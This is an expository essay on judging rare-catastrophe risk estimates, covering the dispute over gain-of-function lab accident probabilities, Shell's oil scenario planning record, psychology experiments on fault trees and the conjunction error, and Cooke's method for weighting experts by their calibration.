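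Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these averages did not apply to his laboratory. He lowered the probability of an accident to account for each of the laboratory's additional safeguards and estimated about one accident in tens of billions of years, which is longer than the age of the universe.

| Factor | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
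| A worker is infected | 0.2% per laboratory-year, from accident records | far lower, because of special facilities, equipment and training |
| The infection spreads | 5 to 60%, from outbreak models | far lower, because of vaccination, antiviral drugs and quarantine |
| The virus can cause a human pandemic | assumed | doubtful, since spread between ferrets may not mean spread between people |
| Result | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory-year | once in tens of billions of years |

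Fouchier had a reasonable case against the first factor, because none of the four infections involved a virus and the records cover many kinds of laboratory. But even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, the absence of viral infections would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about 1 in 680 per laboratory-year. Many did not involve viruses, so the evidence is weaker still. The rate could be well below 0.2 per cent, but the records cannot show that it is millions of times lower.

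Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that Fouchier had little data to support such large reductions. His result also depends heavily on the safeguards failing independently. If one accident in 1,000 begins with a mistake that defeats every safeguard, at least one in 1,000 will get through, however many safeguards there are.

Laboratory staff sometimes misjudge how dangerous a sample is. In 2014 CDC laboratories sent out anthrax bacteria that staff wrongly believed were dead, and a sample of a milder bird flu that was contaminated with H5N1. Someone who thinks a sample is harmless may not wear full protection, report an exposure or go into quarantine. Vaccination would still help, but several of the other safeguards would fail together. The reactor estimates of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ that the AEC's staff judged useless in the 1960s were also far lower than experience could support.

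Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is the more credible of the two because its first factor is based on counts of actual accidents, though the estimate could easily be ten or a hundred times too high for an exceptionally careful laboratory. Its second factor has much less support because it describes how a virus that does not circulate among people would spread among them.

### What accident records can settle

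Laboratory records can show how often workers become infected if laboratories report infections and someone counts the laboratory-years. They also show that infections with dangerous viruses occur under strict containment. After the SARS outbreak of 2003 ended, laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing caught the virus. In Beijing it spread outside the laboratory and killed one person before health officials stopped it. These cases support Lipsitch and Inglesby on the chance of infection and Fouchier on the value of quarantine, although SARS is easier to contain than influenza.

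In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus also escaped from the Pirbright laboratory site in England and infected cattle on nearby farms. If, for illustration, 20 laboratories worldwide had done comparable work for 50 years, the chance of even one escape would have been about 2 per cent at the rate DHS calculated for Kansas in 2012. At the 2010 rate, about 24 escapes would have been expected. Pirbright was an older site with faulty drains, so its escape does not test the Kansas design, but it is a reason to doubt that the risk at such laboratories in general is as low as the 2012 figure.

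The records contain much less evidence about pandemics. Many virologists suspect that the Russian flu of 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because the virus closely resembled strains from the 1950s. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed, so neither side can use it as evidence. Even a confirmed case would not show how likely a particular modified virus is to cause a pandemic.

### Relative risk and US policy

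In October 2014 the US government paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and the National Institutes of Health commissioned the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the research's risks and benefits. Gryphon's *Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain of Function Research* (2016) mainly compared the risk from accidents involving modified viruses with the risk from accidents involving unmodified ones, because there was too little data on human error in laboratories to estimate absolute risk confidently.

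If both viruses are in the same laboratory, the unknown chance of an infection is the same for each and cancels out of the ratio. The ratio then depends only on how easily each virus would spread and how many people it would kill. Siu and colleagues had made the same point about comparing a reactor before and after a change. The chances do not cancel if staff handle the modified virus more carefully. The ratio is also not enough to decide whether the research is acceptable. Ten times the risk may be tolerable if the original risk is 1 in a billion a year, but probably not if it is 1 in 1,000.

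An analyst who needs absolute figures can at least enter ranges. *Event Tree Details and Probabilities* (2024), which describes a model of laboratory incidents, uses a uniform distribution when only the lowest and highest failure probabilities are known, and a triangular one that peaks at the typical value when that value is also known. For ranges wider than a factor of ten, it uses a logarithmic scale. For a safeguard that fails between once in 1,000 and once in 10 uses, a uniform distribution gives an average of about 1 in 20 on an ordinary scale and 1 in 47 on a logarithmic one. The model's documentation cites DHS's 2012 assessment, so anyone using the model should check whether it reuses any of the inputs that the National Research Council rejected.

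In December 2017 the government replaced the funding pause with case-by-case review. A broader policy, issued in 2024, was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump ordered that it be replaced within 120 days. His order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and suspended it elsewhere until the new policy was ready. The September 2025 deadline passed without a new policy. The order defined the research by its possible effects on a pathogen and on society, and set no probability threshold, so officials could apply it without deciding whether Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate was better than Fouchier's.

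## Shell's scenarios and the price of oil

In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut their output in response to Western support for Israel in the Yom Kippur war, and within a few months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. Planners at Royal Dutch Shell had been telling the company's managers for two years to expect something like this. Business schools have taught the story ever since as the great success of scenario planning. Unlike the analysts who assessed the Kansas laboratory, Shell's planners mostly left out probabilities, so judging their record requires comparing what they wrote with what happened and with what the company did.

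### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn, an American strategist, was known for arguing that a country could survive a nuclear war. He founded the Hudson Institute in 1961 and took the scenario method from military planning to companies. Fosbrook (2017) explains in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* that the method was appealing because numerical forecasts mostly extended recent trends, whereas stories could include political and social changes that nobody knew how to calculate.

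Shell introduced such a forecasting system in 1965, using a computer to plan six years ahead. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) recount in *Living in the Futures* that a planning manager named Jimmy Davidson assigned Ted Newland that year to think about the future. Newland's study of the year 2000 cast doubt on endless growth in oil supplies. Pierre Wack, who had tried out Kahn's approach at Shell's French company, joined the London planners in 1971. By then American scenario writers tended to attach likelihoods to their stories and French writers tended to describe what ought to happen, but Newland and Wack wanted stories that only had to be plausible.

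Wack's experiment in France had combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would open up the oil market. This produced four scenarios, each with an obvious strategy, but no basis for choosing between them. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, admits that the first company-wide set, in 1971, had the same fault. Its four scenarios were internally consistent and covered a wide range, but managers could do nothing with them.

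Wack concluded that planners should first separate what was already determined from what was still uncertain. If heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, for example, towns downstream will flood within days. To find what was already determined about oil, the planners asked what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would begin to shrink in the later 1970s, so it would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and oil in the ground would keep its value better than money in the bank. Wack decided that no country had both the oil and the motive to pump as much as importers expected to buy.

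"Predetermined" is too strong a word for this because, unlike rain that has already fallen, a government's intentions can change. But the reasoning was specific enough for a manager to dispute.

### Three miracles

In September 1972 the planners showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. In three of them, the A family, oil supplies were disrupted in 1975, when the producers were due to renegotiate prices. The B family described how the world might avoid a disruption. One B scenario depended on ten years of slow economic growth, and another assumed that everyone would muddle through.

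In the last B scenario, oil stayed plentiful, as most of Shell's managers expected. The planners called it "three miracles" after the conditions it required. Explorers had to find large reserves in every promising region at once. Producing countries had to be willing to deplete their oil as fast as their customers wanted. And because there would be no spare capacity, there could be no disruptions to supply, such as a war in the Middle East.

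In a fault tree, these conditions would meet at an AND gate, since business as usual needed all of them. The planners used probabilities for the first condition. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30 per cent chance of yielding enough oil. If three regions were independent, the chance that all would succeed would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. Better drilling technology might help everywhere at once, which would raise the combined chance, but not above 30 per cent.

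This made managers defend the assumptions behind their own plans instead of attacking the planners' story. Even so, Wack estimates that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios.

### What the planners had written before October 1973

The best evidence comes from documents written before the crisis. Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, quotes from his own copies of the company's original scenario booklets in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. Turnbull (2022) uses British government archives in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*.

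| Date | Source | What it envisaged |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Shell forecast, described as probabilistic | at most $2.75 a barrel by 1975 and $3.50 by 1985 |
| October 1971 | Shell's warning to the British prime minister | a major energy crisis in 10 to 25 years |
| September 1972 | Six scenarios for Shell's top managers | disruption in 1975 in three of them |
| January 1973 | Shell planning book | disruption before 1980 in three scenarios; highest price $6.15 |
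| May 1973 | Shell report on oil and the world economy | one scenario, a threat to industrial countries, based on "an extreme assumption" |
| May 1973 | British government think tank | $3.75, $6 or $9 a barrel |

By January 1974 the Gulf producers' official price was above $11, nearly twice the highest figure in Shell's book from a year earlier. The planners also got the timing wrong, by about two years in the 1972 scenarios and by much more in the 1971 warning. They had expected a price negotiation to set off the crisis, not a war, although the third miracle shows that they knew a war could do it. They were right about the direction of the change and its cause, a market with no slack in which producers gained by selling less.

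That was better than some official forecasts. In May 1973 Britain's trade and industry department still expected oil prices to fall. The think tank that came closest to the actual price was run by Victor Rothschild, Shell's former research director, and its members included staff on loan from Shell. BP also gave the British government a warning similar to Shell's, and Andersson (2020) reports in *Ghost in a Shell* that a BP study had predicted limits on supply from the producers' cartel, OPEC, as early as 1967.

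### Wack's account and two others

Wack published his account twelve years after the crisis, when he was advising other companies on scenarios. He writes that by 1973 the planners had stopped treating the disruption as one possibility among several and compared Shell to a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. They kept only two "phantom" alternatives, in which the crisis came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too soon.

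The rapids metaphor is hard to date. Jefferson first finds the term in an October 1974 booklet, published a year after the embargo, and credits it to a colleague, Gareth Price. Turnbull illustrates a September 1972 presentation with a river diagram from the 1974 booklet, while Andersson says work on the Rapids scenarios began in 1971. Wilkinson and Kupers list two energy-shortage scenarios that came nine months after the January 1973 set, which would date them to October 1973, the month of the embargo. The May 1973 report shows that the planners were paying special attention to a possible crisis before it happened, but the most confident version of the warning may partly reflect hindsight.

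Jefferson has a personal stake in this account. He recalls telling Shell's chairman, before joining the company, that oil would cost $10 to $12 after the price agreement expired. That forecast is closer to the actual price than any in the table, but it relies on his memory, whereas readers can check his quotations from the booklets.

Andersson, a historian who worked in Shell's scenario archive, argues that Shell also used the scenarios to persuade its own managers, Western governments and the public that the world still needed big oil companies. In her reading, the sets repeatedly contrast a harmonious world of free markets with a chaotic one run by governments. Turnbull finds something similar in Britain, where Shell wanted the government to encourage energy saving so that OPEC would have less power and ministers would have less reason to nationalise oil.

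Shell's warning could be both sincere and self-serving, and the company believed it enough to spend money on it. The contrast Andersson describes also fits some sets of scenarios better than others, since in 1972 the planners used the comfortable scenarios to show that a comfortable future was unlikely. Her evidence still matters for judging accuracy, because if planners choose scenarios partly for their effect on an audience, the set is not a neutral sample of what they think might happen.

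### Did the scenarios make Shell rich?

According to a popular account, Shell rose from seventh to second among the major oil companies because it was prepared for the 1973 oil shock. Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning* repeats the claim with a "reportedly" and adds that scholars dispute the cause. The ranking also depends on whether one counts profits, sales or reserves.

Some decisions do trace back to the planners. Davidson later recalled that the work of Newland and his close colleagues had "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. In 1973, for example, Shell bought half of Gulf Oil's nuclear business, which was developing a new type of reactor. Shell left the venture in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. The early scenarios had been right about oil, but one of the best-documented decisions to follow from them was an expensive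 mistake. Wack also says that giving Shell's national companies more freedom to respond to the crisis in their own ways helped Shell adjust faster, but he gives no figures.

Other things could explain a rise in the rankings. Shell and its partner Esso discovered the large Brent oilfield in the North Sea in 1971. Shell was already more decentralised than its rivals. Higher prices brought all the oil companies very large profits, and how much each lost to nationalisation depended on where its fields were. Chance may also have played a part. If the seven companies had been reshuffled at random, the last would have had a two-in-seven (29 per cent) chance of finishing first or second, and business writers would have tried to explain the success of whichever company rose.

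Wilkinson spent nearly a decade on Shell's scenario team, and Kupers was a senior executive at the company. They interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the scenario work and found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments, including the 1970s oil crises, better than other companies. Their finding carries weight because both had good reason to want such examples.

### The second oil shock and the price collapse

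Oil prices jumped again in 1979, after a revolution overthrew the Shah of Iran. *The Economist* credited Wack with enabling Shell to anticipate both shocks, in a passage quoted in Mechanical Dolphin's *This is Wack*. Jefferson disagrees, and thinks Wack and Newland paid too little attention to the risk that the Shah would fall. He had a hunch in 1976 that this would happen, but only one colleague on the team took it seriously.

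One of three Shell scenarios from 1977, "Relapse", included conflict in the Middle East, while another, "Carter Miracle", had the American president restoring the world's confidence. In June 1978 a booklet mentioned a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. The planners' list was therefore complete by a lenient standard, but a single mention of a coup in two possible countries gave managers little to act on.

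In November 1979 Jefferson, who had moved to Shell's European organisation, issued a scenario called "Hard Times" in which prices rose sharply, fell and then partly recovered. Prices followed that pattern over the next seven years. He says he used the scenario in 1981 to talk Shell's refining planners out of expanding. The central team issued its own "Hard Times" in March 1981, but Jefferson faults the team for not preparing soon enough for the 1986 price collapse. Wilkinson and Kupers add that Shell's top managers largely ignored the scenarios of the 1980s.

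### The financial crisis and the energy transition

In 2007 Shell built a detailed computer model of the world's energy system for its next long-term scenarios. The two scenarios, published in 2008, were "Scramble", in which countries competed for energy, and "Blueprints", in which they cooperated on climate change. Oil reached about $147 a barrel that July and had fallen below $40 by December. "Scramble" matched the anxiety about supplies, but a scenario that runs to 2050 gives little information about a single year.

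Wilkinson and Kupers name three developments that did not fit the model: the 2008 financial crisis, the American shale gas boom, and Germany's decision to speed up its move to renewable energy after Fukushima. Although the planners had not foreseen the financial crisis, they had already used the model to trace the effects of a deep recession, which helped them give Shell's executives new recession scenarios within days of the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

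Shell's planners were supposed to question the company's assumptions, but for about the first 15 years their scenarios largely left out climate change, which later became the main argument against oil. Andersson found almost nothing in the scenario archive from before the late 1980s about how burning fossil fuels affects the atmosphere. Jefferson points to a section on climate in a British set of scenarios from October 1986, but that is only slightly earlier.

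Shell's planners were sometimes far ahead on renewable energy. In 1977 they singled out solar panels as the non-oil source most likely to challenge coal and nuclear power, though not before the twenty-first century. A 1992 scenario, "New Frontiers", had solar and other renewables producing electricity more cheaply than fossil fuels in many places by 2020, which proved correct. But of the two scenarios from 2001, one had renewables stalling after two decades of growth, with solar power confined to niche markets, and the other relied heavily on hydrogen fuel cells spreading after 2025. Solar power has long since spread beyond niche markets, and hydrogen cars remain rare.

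Jefferson concludes that new technology has spread at the fast end of the range in Shell's 2008 and 2013 scenarios, while government policy has moved at the slow end. Reading scenarios this way is useful because it shows which assumption was too cautious and which was too hopeful.

Newer scenarios are harder to judge because some describe how to reach a goal. "Sky", from 2018, shows how the world could meet the Paris climate agreement's target, so missing that target would not make it a bad forecast. Shell's 2025 set includes both exploratory and goal-based scenarios. In "Surge", artificial intelligence drives rapid economic growth, and in "Archipelagos", countries put their own security first. "Horizon" assumes net-zero emissions in 2050 and describes what that would require. Most of what these scenarios describe is too far in the future to check.

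### Why the record is hard to score

Wilkinson and Kupers count 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates at Shell between November 1971 and 2013. Early sets contained six or seven scenarios, and two became normal from 1989. Two per round would make 68, but some rounds only revised earlier work. A fair guess is between 50 and 100 scenarios, not counting the many narrower ones for single countries or projects, and most people who have heard of Shell's scenarios know about only one.

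Counting hits among Shell's other scenarios wouldn't show much about their accuracy, because the sets often covered opposite outcomes. In a January 1976 booklet, the planners expected nuclear power to approach half of all electricity by 1990, but they also included a "nuclear disappointment" case. Nuclear power never came close to half of the world's electricity, so the booklet can be cited both against Shell's record and in its defense.

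Stated probabilities would have resolved this. Suppose one planner thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that oil will be expensive in five years, and another thinks there is a 10 per cent chance. Both could publish the same two scenarios, one with expensive oil and one with cheap oil, and claim success whatever happened. If they also published their probabilities, a reader could score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with lower scores being better. If oil turns out to be expensive, the outcome counts as 1, so the first planner scores (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and the second scores (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81.

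A set of scenarios without assigned probabilities can still fail if the outcome falls outside all of them, as the price of oil did in 1974. Planners can avoid this by widening the range, but a set that allows for any outcome doesn't help someone decide whether to build a refinery.

### The reply that scenarios are not forecasts

Planners object to judging scenarios by whether they come true. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) says that scenarios are not "projections, predictions, or preferences". One member of the team recalled telling colleagues who congratulated them on getting 1973 right, "We're not forecasters", and comparing the planners to personal trainers. On this view, a scenario succeeds if it helps managers notice change sooner and make better decisions, even if it never comes true.

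The reply is fair to much of Shell's work, such as the recession scenarios of 2008, but it fits the famous case of the 1973 oil embargo badly. Wack says that the planners "knew" before the embargo that a disruption would happen, and the report of May 1973 contained only one scenario. That was close to an undated forecast. Shell has also claimed credit for foresight. Its head of scenarios told EarthSky that the method had helped the company understand the oil price problems of the 1970s "in advance".

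Judging scenarios by the decisions they influence is also demanding, because it requires a dated record of what managers planned before they saw the scenarios and what they changed afterwards, as well as an estimate of how each plan would have turned out. According to the introduction to Wack's article, Shell sold its excess oil in 1981 before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling after the outbreak of the Iran-Iraq war. This would be good evidence if internal papers showed that Shell's managers had also meant to stockpile and that a scenario changed their minds. The sample would also have to include decisions that went wrong, such as the nuclear investment.

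Surveys are weaker evidence. One survey of 77 large companies, cited by Wilkinson and Kupers, found that formal foresight work helped companies perceive and respond to change, but well-run companies may simply be more likely to do such work. Controlled experiments can show whether scenarios change people's judgements, but not whether a company benefits from those changes. A scenario's influence is also not a measure of its quality. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, think that Shell's later scenarios had a far deeper impact than the early ones, though they were perhaps less farsighted.

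Wack reports that a third of Shell's decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. Comparing how those centres and the others fared in the crisis would have been a better test, though an imperfect one, because the managers who acted on the scenarios may have been abler anyway. Wack does not report how either group fared.

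## Experiments on fault trees, scenarios and expert probabilities

Case histories such as Shell's do not separate the effect of a method from other influences. Psychologists can isolate that effect by randomly assigning people to see a scenario or not, or to see either a complete fault tree or one with branches missing. The participants are often students who spend a few minutes on a task that does not matter to them, so the experiments are a better guide to common errors of judgement than to the quality of professional work.

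### A fault tree with missing branches

In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked college students about the reasons a car might fail to start. They showed 93 students a tree with six named causes, such as battery or fuel problems, and a seventh branch for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six named causes removed. Anyone who noticed that these causes were missing should have added their share of failures to "all other problems".

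Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results, along with those for professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average:

| Participants | Branches removed | "Other", full tree | "Other", pruned tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
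| 16 mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. But in their data, the mechanics moved their estimate for "other" about 40 per cent of the way to the correct value, while students with the same tree moved theirs 16 per cent. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later experiment, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased. They still did not correct fully for what was missing.

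Part of the error may come from how people sort causes. A worn spark plug belongs under ignition in the full tree, but someone who sees no ignition branch could reasonably call it an engine fault. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees?*, separated this ambiguity from forgetting and found that both contributed. Forgetting was the more general problem, because people judge how likely a cause is by how easily examples come to mind.

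The way the tree is drawn also affects how people judge the branches that remain. In the 1978 study, people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one, although nothing about the car had changed.

The error in a PRA's total depends on how much of the risk is missing. Suppose an engineer estimates the listed causes perfectly but, like the mechanics, assigns 21.5 per cent of failures to "other" when the true share is 44.1 per cent. The listed causes produce 55.9 of every 100 failures, so the engineer infers a total of about 71 (55.9 ÷ 0.785), which is 29 per cent too low. That would be a very good result by the standards of reactor safety. Underestimating "other" is dangerous when the missing branches carry nearly all the risk, as floods probably did at Fukushima.

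### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high.

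The two answers cannot both be right, since every case of an invasion followed by a suspension is also a case of a suspension. Psychologists call this the conjunction error. Students made it too, giving a probability of 2.2 per cent for a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1 per cent for such a flood caused by a Californian earthquake.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves, and the experiment does not show which group was wrong. Those who read the detailed story may have judged it too likely. Or those who saw the bare question may never have thought of Poland, which would make their figure too low for the same reason that the students' figure for "other" was. Either way, the probability forecasters gave depended on how much of the sequence of events the question described.

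In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins discusses psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that many such errors disappear when a question asks about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. When they asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. The share was 25 per cent when students were asked how many of 100 men were in each group, and 11 per cent when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

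An event tree similarly protects against the conjunction error, because the analyst estimates each step separately and adding a step cannot raise the result. Scenarios published without probabilities contain no visible conjunction error, but a reader may still make one when deciding which scenario to believe.

### What scenario exercises do to experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, also tested how working through scenarios affected experts' probabilities. He had them imagine in detail how Canada might break up and how Japan's economy might develop. Their probabilities added up to about 100 per cent before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158 per cent (Econlib 2006, summarising Tetlock's 2005 book).

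LeCompte adds, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, that the effect grew with the amount of detail and was larger for scenarios of change than for those in which things stayed the same. It was strongest among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who draw on many ideas instead of one grand theory. Foxes were otherwise his best forecasters. Their willingness to take unfamiliar possibilities seriously usually helped them, but with scenarios it left them with too many possibilities that all seemed likely.

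Dividing every probability by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100 per cent without restoring the original probabilities. Suppose an expert starts with a 30 per cent chance of a break-up and a 70 per cent chance that Canada stays whole, and the exercise raises only the first figure, to 88 per cent. After rescaling, the chance of a break-up is 56 per cent, not the original 30.

Canada did not break up, so the exercise made the forecasts worse. This is weak evidence about accuracy in general, because an exercise that makes change seem more likely will make forecasts less accurate whenever change does not happen, and in 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only about one percentage point. LeCompte therefore describes the evidence that scenario exercises reduce accuracy as limited. Exercises about the past had a clearer benefit. When experts imagined how events might have turned out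 differently, they remembered their old forecasts more accurately, which matters to anyone compiling a track record from interviews.

People can easily be taught to make the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 100 per cent. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to run from 2011 to 2015, trained volunteer forecasters for less than an hour a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course taught this rule. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls the project's training a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases worked.

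Planners usually claim that scenarios make managers less certain. Paul Schoemaker (1993) found that MBA students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios, although implausible scenarios could have the opposite effect. Most people's ranges are too narrow. Slovic and colleagues report that when people give a range they are 98 per cent sure of, the true value lies outside it 20 to 50 per cent of the time, instead of 2 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve, those ranges would have to be about 1.8 to 3.5 times as wide to contain the true value 98 per cent of the time. The students' ranges moved in the right direction, but wider ranges are an improvement only if they contain the true value more often.

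Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) examined framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when a description of the same options stresses losses instead of gains. Participants who had done scenario planning were less swayed by the wording than those who had not. This benefits a manager choosing between plans, even if every scenario proves wrong.

It is harder to establish whether companies gain from any of this, because nobody assigns them to scenario planning at random. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) compared firms in two British industries, water supply and IT consultancy, and found some association between scenario planning and better financial results, but they described both studies as exploratory. René Rohrbeck and Menes Etingue Kum (2018) had a better design. They rated large firms' preparations for the future in 2008 and looked up the firms' results in 2015, when the well-prepared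 ones were 33 per cent more profitable than average. The 2015 profits can't have paid for planning done in 2008, but well-run firms may still have been more likely to plan.

fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of prediction tools for diplomats, finds robust evidence for forecasting by people whom organisers have selected and trained. It warns that some of the tools in use may be little more than snake oil.

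### Weighting experts by test questions

When there are no failure records, analysts have to ask experts for probabilities, and experts are often overconfident. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and none of them did. If each range had really had a 50% chance and the engineers' errors were independent, the probability of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. But engineers who use the same theories tend to make similar errors, so agreement among seven of them is weaker evidence than seven independent judgments would be.

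Very small probabilities are the least trustworthy. In another study, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were wrong 10 per cent of the time.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts whose stated uncertainty proves accurate. Each expert states a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for the unknown quantities, and does the same for about ten test questions from the same field whose answers the analyst knows. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5 per cent of the true answers will fall below the lowest figure, 45 per cent in each of the two middle intervals and 5 per cent above the highest. The analyst measures the departure from this pattern as

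I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the expected share of answers in each interval and sᵢ the actual share. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For N questions it is approximately the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × I.

Suppose ten true answers fall into one expert's four intervals as 1, 4, 4 and 1. The expert's calibration score is 0.83. If they fall into another expert's intervals as 3, 2, 2 and 3, six of the ten lie outside a range that should miss only one, and the score is 0.002, some 450 times lower. The analyst then multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a threshold. Calibration scores vary by factors of hundreds and narrowness usually by much less, so an expert cannot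 gain much weight by giving ranges that are too narrow.

In the 1990s the NRC and the European Commission used test questions of this kind in a joint study of the consequences of reactor accidents. They asked experts, for example, how widely a plume of radioactive material would spread downwind. Scientists had measured how harmless tracer gases spread after release, so the analysts could check the experts' answers against those measurements. The method suits this subject well because the test questions closely resemble the questions that matter.

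A combined forecast will look good on the questions used to set its weights. Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) therefore took 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, calculated the weights from 80 per cent of the test questions in each, and scored the combined forecast on the rest. They repeated this for every possible split. On a score that multiplies calibration by narrowness, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If each method had been equally likely to score higher in any given study, a result at least that good would occur about once in 1,500 attempts.

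That score has two parts, informativeness and calibration. The weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equal averages, but their calibration score was only about 75 per cent as high. Narrower ranges may well be worth a small loss of calibration when forecasting a plume of gas, but they may not be for a catastrophe, because the decision often depends on the extreme values that a narrower range cuts off.

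Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi (2021) tested whether experts who performed well had merely been lucky. They shuffled experts at random between panels and found that chance could not produce differences in performance as large as the real ones. Some experts are therefore reliably better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least on questions whose answers can be checked.

### Beyond the test questions

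Ten test questions cannot show whether an expert's estimate of one in 10,000 is accurate. They check only the outer 5 per cent at each end of the expert's distribution, where an average of 0.5 correct answers should fall if the expert is well calibrated. Two experts with identical scores could still disagree a thousandfold about the probability of extreme outcomes.

Accuracy also depends on how far ahead forecasters look. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that it was very hard for anyone to do appreciably better than chance when looking five years ahead, and that those who did were no better than simple extrapolation. Individual skill did carry over to some extent. LeCompte notes that the people who did best on Tetlock's short-term questions also did best on his longer ones, but this ranking doesn't show that they did much better than chance on the longer ones.

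In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. As forecasts looked further ahead, accuracy fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

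The nuclear result is encouraging because many sceptics think forecasts 25 years ahead are worthless. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance", and between 5 and 25 per cent of cases changed over the 25 years. The samples were small and the forecasters hurried. The specialists' advantage also depended on how a few close calls turned out. It would have grown if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

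When people extend a short-term probability to a longer period, they tend to raise it too little. An event with a constant 10 per cent chance in each five-year period has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of happening at least once in 25 years. Someone who starts with too high a five-year figure and then raises it too little can end up near the right answer, so an accurate long-range forecast does not prove that the reasoning was sound.

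An epidemiologist who forecasts next month's influenza cases has data from last month and dozens of past seasons, and soon finds out when a forecast is wrong. Little of this helps with a virus that nobody has seen. The epidemiologist may still know more than anyone else about how such a virus could spread, but accurate forecasts of seasonal influenza do not measure that knowledge.

### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

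In 2000 the UN's climate panel published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, based on four storylines about population, economic growth and technology. It declined to say how likely any of them was. In 2001 it used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100. Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* that governments needed to know how likely the top of that range was. He argued that if the experts would not say, readers who knew less would make their own guesses.

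Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakićenović, who helped write the scenarios, replied that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated observation, whereas emissions depend on choices people have yet to make. They argued that assigning a probability to such a scenario would only disguise ignorance as expert opinion.

Their point about repetition fails if probability is a degree of belief, as Kaplan and Garrick treated it. Their point about choice is stronger, because a government deciding whether to tax carbon should not treat its own decision as a matter of chance. But experts could still state how likely high emissions would be with and without the tax, which would answer most of Schneider's complaint.

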